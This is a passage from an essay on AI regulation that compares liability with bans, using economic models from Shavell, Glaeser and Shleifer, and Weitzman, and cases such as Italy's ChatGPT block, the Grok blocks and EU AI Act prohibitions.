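| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | All the harm, if the model was defective and the defect caused it | Keep records for six years |
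| Private certification | Nothing | Pass an annual audit |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing | Publish safety and transparency reports |

Ball has suggested that a safe harbour could end above some level of damage, such as $500 million. This would protect developers from many smaller suits but leave them liable for the disasters that most need preventing. SB 3444 instead protects them from the largest suits, where extra care is worth most to society.

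### Why so little has passed

The cost to developers partly explains how these attempts have fared. The Commission withdrew its directive citing competitiveness, and OpenAI opposed liability in SB 1047 but supported protection from liability in SB 3444. But developers don't always resist liability. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support, and Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A company that thinks its safeguards are better than its competitors' may gain from a rule that makes careless companies pay.

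Uncertainty about the effects of liability seems to have mattered less. Newsom doubted that SB 1047 would target the right models, but a year later he signed a transparency law that is equally open to that objection, because it also covers only large models. There is little evidence on how liability affects AI companies, but most of the AI rules that legislatures have passed also have little evidence behind them.

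The belief that existing law is enough better fits which measures have passed. AB 316 adjusts ordinary tort law and the Product Liability Directive updates rules from 1985, while bills that would create special liability for AI have mostly stalled. The argument is somewhat convincing in the United States, where dozens of suits against AI companies are already proceeding under existing law. It is weaker in Europe when politicians cite the AI Act, because victims can't use that law to claim compensation.

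These explanations are hard to separate, since a politician who worries about driving companies away can also say that existing law is sufficient. The failure of liability bills in Congress also does not prove much about liability in particular, because Congress has struggled to pass AI bills of any sort, including those that would have freed developers from state rules.

Liability may be easier to enact when it applies to many industries. The Product Liability Directive covers kettles and cars as well as AI, so consumer groups had reasons to support it that were unrelated to AI, and AI developers were only some of the companies affected. The ARCH Act would apply to a handful of companies with a great deal to lose, and the people it would compensate don't yet know they will need it.

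## Why a ban can be easier to impose, and when it is not

Gans claims only in a footnote that bans are easier to impose than liability, and he doesn't argue for it. He calls imposing liability "a relatively optimistic practical assumption" and leaves it to future researchers to model the difficulty. Most bills that would create special liability for AI have failed, which fits his claim. But a ban also has to get through a legislature, and companies then have to obey it.

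### What a ban can do without

Older research on accidents supplies most of the missing argument. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A ban is the bluntest form of safety regulation, and it has four practical advantages over liability.

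A court enforcing a ban only has to decide whether the company did what the law forbids. It doesn't have to determine how much each victim lost or whether the AI system caused the loss. Legislators have to weigh harm against benefit when they write the ban, but only once, and they only need to know which is larger.

A breach of a ban is also often easier to observe than the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Anyone can check online whether a company still offers a banned chatbot, but a voter who read its false answers before an election may never learn that they were false.

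A ban takes effect before the harm, so it can protect people whom money can't compensate. It could even apply to the risk of extinction, after which nobody could collect damages.

Finally, a ban relies less on the developer's wealth. Suppose releasing a system would earn a developer $100 million, the system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and victims would win in court half the time. The developer would have only a 10% chance of paying damages, so the damages would have to reach $1 billion to cancel its gain. A fine for breaking a ban doesn't require a disaster. If the authorities caught 90% of breaches, a fine of about $111 million would be enough. A developer with $200 million could pay the fine but not the damages.

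A developer with almost no money could ignore the fine as easily as the damages. The authorities would then have to stop the developer directly, for instance by blocking its service. A ban gives them legal grounds to do so before the system hurts anyone.

The other two considerations on Shavell's list often favour liability. A developer tends to know more than a regulator about what its system can do. Liability also costs little to run until harm occurs, while a regulator has to monitor even companies that never do any damage. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

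### The cost of catching violations

*A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why governments often forbid things that economists would rather tax. One of its examples is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. A Sunday tax would do less damage, because people who badly wanted a drink could still buy one by paying it. But shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through their books to prove it. To enforce the ban, the inspector only has to drive past, and any passer-by can report an open shop.

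In their model, an enforcer receives a reward for each conviction and acts only if the reward exceeds the cost. Suppose proving any violation in court costs the enforcer 3. Discovering an unpaid tax costs another 4, but noticing a firm operating despite a ban costs nothing. Half the firms gain 10 from operating and half gain 2, and each firm that operates does 8 of harm. Ideally, only the high-gain firms would operate. The table shows society's average gain per firm, excluding enforcement costs.

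| Enforcer's reward for a conviction | Tax of 8 | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |

With a reward of 8, the enforcer checks for unpaid tax, and the low-gain firms close. With a reward of 5, the enforcer does not check, so every firm operates untaxed. The ban is then better, although it also closes firms that do more good than harm. With a reward of 2, neither rule has any effect. The government could offer larger rewards, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that this would encourage enforcers to bring bad cases.

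They suggest that the same reasoning applies to liability, where the victim is the enforcer and the damages are the reward, so the incentive to enforce varies greatly with their size. The writers who sued Anthropic had a strong reason to do so, while someone who lost $2 because of a chatbot's false statement has no such reason.

Some bans on AI would be as hard to enforce as the Sunday tax. A public chatbot is as visible as an open shop, but a company could train a forbidden model inside its own data centre, and an employer could secretly run emotion-reading software on video of its staff. To catch either, an inspector would have to get inside, know what to look for and understand the records.

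### When a ban beats weak liability

Suppose releasing a system earns its developer $100 million, benefits no one else, and causes $1 billion of harm to outsiders with probability p. Victims can collect at most $100 million, and they succeed only half the time. Even if harm were certain, the developer would expect to pay only $50 million, so it releases the system whatever the value of p.

Society's expected gain from release, in millions of dollars, is 100 − 1,000p. A ban yields a gain of zero, so it is better than this weak form of liability only when p is above 10%.

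| Chance of harm | Society's gain with weak liability, in millions | With a ban | With full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −400 | 0 | 0 |

Full liability does at least as well as either alternative at every level of risk, as long as the developer estimates the risk correctly. It leads the developer to release the system when p is below 10% and to withhold it when p is higher. The example therefore supports a ban only where a government can't make liability work. At a 20% chance of harm, the developer would also withhold the system if victims always won their claims and could collect more than $500 million.

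A regulator that knew each system's chance of causing harm could get the same result as full liability by banning only the systems above 10%. A ban is harder to get right when the regulator can't tell which systems those are. Suppose developers want to release 100 systems, of which 90 have a 2% chance of causing harm and 10 have a 50% chance. With weak liability, society gains $7.2 billion from the safer systems and loses $4 billion from the others, for a total gain of $3.2 billion. Banning all 100 would give up that gain. A blanket ban is worthwhile only if the average chance of harm exceeds 10%, and here it is 6.8%. If 30 of the 100 systems had the higher risk, the average would be 16.4% and a blanket ban would save society $6.4 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing before approval, which is a way to avoid treating all 100 alike.

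### Limits and prices

Economists have another reason for sometimes preferring a limit to a price, even when both are easy to enforce. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that doesn't know exactly what it costs a firm to do what society wants, such as emitting cleaner air. If the regulator sets a price, the firm decides how clean the air will be. If the regulator orders a particular level, the air will be that clean, but the cost could be higher or lower than expected. The advantage of the price over the order is roughly

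Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of a little more cleanliness, and C″ is how fast that cost rises. B″ is how fast the benefit of a little more cleanliness changes, and it is negative because that benefit falls. If σ² is 4, C″ is 1 and B″ is −4, Δ is −6, so the order is better. If B″ is −0.5 instead, Δ is 1, so the price is better.

Orders therefore work best when a small shortfall would be disastrous. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a fee for each flight would attract the cheapest planes, but perhaps too few of them. Similarly, if a model became very dangerous only once it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a tax set slightly too low might let a developer build such a model.

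In a footnote, Weitzman makes a practical point similar to Gans's. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly simple to check whether the mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology. When a pass-or-fail test is much cheaper than continuous measurement, regulating by price may be at a great disadvantage from the start.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002) reply in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's main result holds only if the government has to charge the same rate whatever the level of harm. A tax that rose steeply near the danger point would give firms a strong reason to stay away from it. Full liability gives them that reason automatically, because the developer pays for whatever harm occurs. Weitzman's formula is therefore an argument against a fixed-rate tax, but not against liability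 that courts can enforce.

### Quick orders

Governments have stopped AI services much faster than courts have awarded damages. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority didn't have to show that ChatGPT had injured anyone, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in the country almost at once. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

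In January 2026 people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines soon followed. All three had restored access by early February, after xAI promised better safeguards. The US order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June worked just as quickly. By comparison, the jury in the Key Largo case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

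These orders were fast partly because each targeted a well-known company that ran the service on its own computers and could switch it off or change it. They pressed companies to add safeguards, as liability is meant to do, but they were temporary, so they don't show that a government could keep a popular system off the market for years.

Even in Italy, some users soon found ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. The Italian authority took until December 2024 to finish its investigation and fine OpenAI 15 million euros, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

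### Lasting prohibitions

The European Union has gone further than these temporary orders. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school.

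A new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The ban came into force almost eleven months after the first countries blocked Grok, so a permanent law took far longer than an emergency order.

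This prohibition shows how a ban can avoid the problems of proof in a lawsuit. The victim doesn't have to put a value on her humiliation or show that a particular image caused her to lose a job. But the authorities still have to establish that the image is realistic, that people could identify her and that she didn't consent. They may also have to decide whether the law covers a general-purpose image generator that blocks such requests but whose safeguards a determined user can bypass.

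Other parts of Article 5 do require evidence of harm. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so proving a breach could involve much the same argument about causation as a lawsuit over a chatbot. The ban on inferring emotions at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so an employer might say that its software was meant to detect tired drivers. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines of about 140 pages on what the prohibitions mean.

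Fines can also be too small to deter a company. A company with a turnover of 1 billion euros could owe at most 70 million for one of these offences. If the banned product earned it 100 million, it would still profit after paying the maximum fine. To stop such a company, the authorities would also have to remove the product from the market.

Under its new enforcement powers, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

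Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes events of October 2026 as the rules' first enforcement test, 20 months after the first prohibitions took effect. Companies may have obeyed Article 5 without facing a case, or few authorities may have been looking for violations. Without inspections or complaints, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

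### Ways around a ban

A ban on a narrowly defined product encourages companies to sell something slightly different. Glaeser and Shleifer describe how Mexican banks got around their government's restrictions on foreign borrowing by obtaining the money through elaborate contracts with Western firms. An AI company could similarly call a social score a fraud check, or put a banned feature in an update to an approved product. A broader definition would close some of these gaps, but it would also forbid more systems whose benefits exceed their harms.

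A ban is harder to impose on open-weight models. It has to stop the developer before publication, because blocking a website has little effect on someone who has already downloaded the model and runs it at home.

A ban can be worse than no ban if it drives users to uncontrolled copies. In the earlier example, a system with a 20% chance of causing harm costs society $100 million if its developer releases it. Assuming harm is proportional to use, a ban that stopped only half the use would cut the loss to $50 million. But if the remaining users switched to copies without safeguards, which had a 40% chance of causing harm, society would lose $150 million.

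Research on illegal drugs suggests the same. *Market for Illegal Goods* criticises earlier work for treating taxes and quantity limits as equivalent while ignoring the cost of enforcing them. It finds that a tax on a legal product can reduce consumption more than a prohibition does, even if some producers go underground to avoid the tax. A legal AI company, like other legal producers, has a known address and money to lose. A government that bans the company's product gives up some influence over its design and may strengthen suppliers it can't influence at all.

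National bans also have limited power over foreign suppliers. Indonesia could make Grok hard to reach within its borders, but it couldn't stop xAI from running the model in the United States. If the harm crosses borders, as with a computer worm, a country that bans a dangerous system remains exposed unless other governments ban it too.

Autonomous weapons show how hard such an agreement can be to reach. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Weapons are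 especially difficult to ban because the governments that would have to accept a ban also buy them. A ban on software for making sexual images of strangers has fewer powerful opponents.

### Lobbying

Whether bans are easier to pass depends partly on how much companies stand to lose. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, weak liability costs the developer an expected $10 million, while a ban costs it the $100 million it would have earned. The developer therefore has ten times as much reason to lobby against a ban as against weak liability. But full liability would also cost it $100 million, because it would have to withhold the system. A company that cares only about profit should therefore resist full liability as strongly as a ban.

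This comparison suggests that bans aren't easier to pass merely because they are bans. Legislators may find a ban easier to explain to voters, especially after a scandal. Established companies sometimes welcome restrictions that keep competitors out, and economists have long used this to explain why governments choose limits over taxes.

Companies can also lobby after a rule has passed. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that the many courts of the American states are harder for industry to influence than one central agency. A company that persuaded the agency to read a ban narrowly would escape it everywhere. But liability leads to rare, very large payments, so a defendant gains a great deal by influencing a single case. In a country with weak courts, a ban that officials enforce through many small decisions may be harder to corrupt than liability.

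### Using both

Governments can combine liability with regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), developers know how much harm they could do but may escape paying for it, while a regulator knows only the average harm and must set one safety standard for everyone. Regulation works better than liability if victims seldom sue, developers have little money, or all developers pose similar risks. If victims always sue and developers can always pay, liability alone is best. Between these extremes, using both is usually better than using either alone.

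Suppose there are equal numbers of low-risk developers, whose accidents each do $4 million of harm, and high-risk developers, whose accidents each do $196 million. A developer that spends x million dollars on safety has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). Victims collect damages in a quarter of cases. The table shows the cost to society, which is safety spending plus expected harm, in millions of dollars.

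| Policy | Low-risk developer | High-risk developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 9 for everyone | Spends 9, total cost 9.4 | Spends 9, total cost 28.6 | 19 |
| Liability alone | Spends 0, total cost 4 | Spends 6, total cost 34 | 19 |
| Liability plus a standard of 1 | Spends 1, total cost 3 | Spends 6, total cost 34 | 18.5 |
| **Best possible** | Spends 1, total cost 3 | Spends 13, total cost 27 | 15 |

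A regulator that relied on the standard alone would set it at 9, which makes low-risk developers waste money and is too lenient for high-risk ones. When liability also applies, the best standard falls to 1. This standard makes low-risk developers take some care, while the threat of damages leads high-risk developers to do more than it requires. The gain is small here because victims rarely collect damages, and high-risk developers still spend less than half of what they should.

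*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a further reason to use both liability and regulation under a negligence rule, even if every victim sues and every developer can pay. Companies don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. When they are very unsure, they tend to take too little care, because a little more barely changes their chance of losing in court. When they are almost sure, they take slightly too much, to be on the safe side. The paper cites genetic engineering as a technology for which the legal standard was very uncertain, and AI developers are in a similar position now. A minimum safety standard can correct the lack of care, but it should again be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the proof with one additional assumption.

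American law already combines prohibition and liability for medicines. A manufacturer has to test a new drug before selling it, and can still be liable if the drug injures someone. Prohibitions can also make lawsuits easier to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, so a victim of a banned AI system would have less to prove. Unless the legislature says otherwise, a company that obeys the law can still be liable for negligence.

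A ban is most useful alongside liability when the forbidden act is easy to check and seldom does any good. Software for making sexual images of people without their consent meets both conditions, unlike image generators in general. A government could also forbid developers to release any model that a test shows could help someone make a biological weapon. If the test was reliable and the regulator could see the results before release, this would give developers a reason to take precautions that ordinary lawsuits don't encourage.
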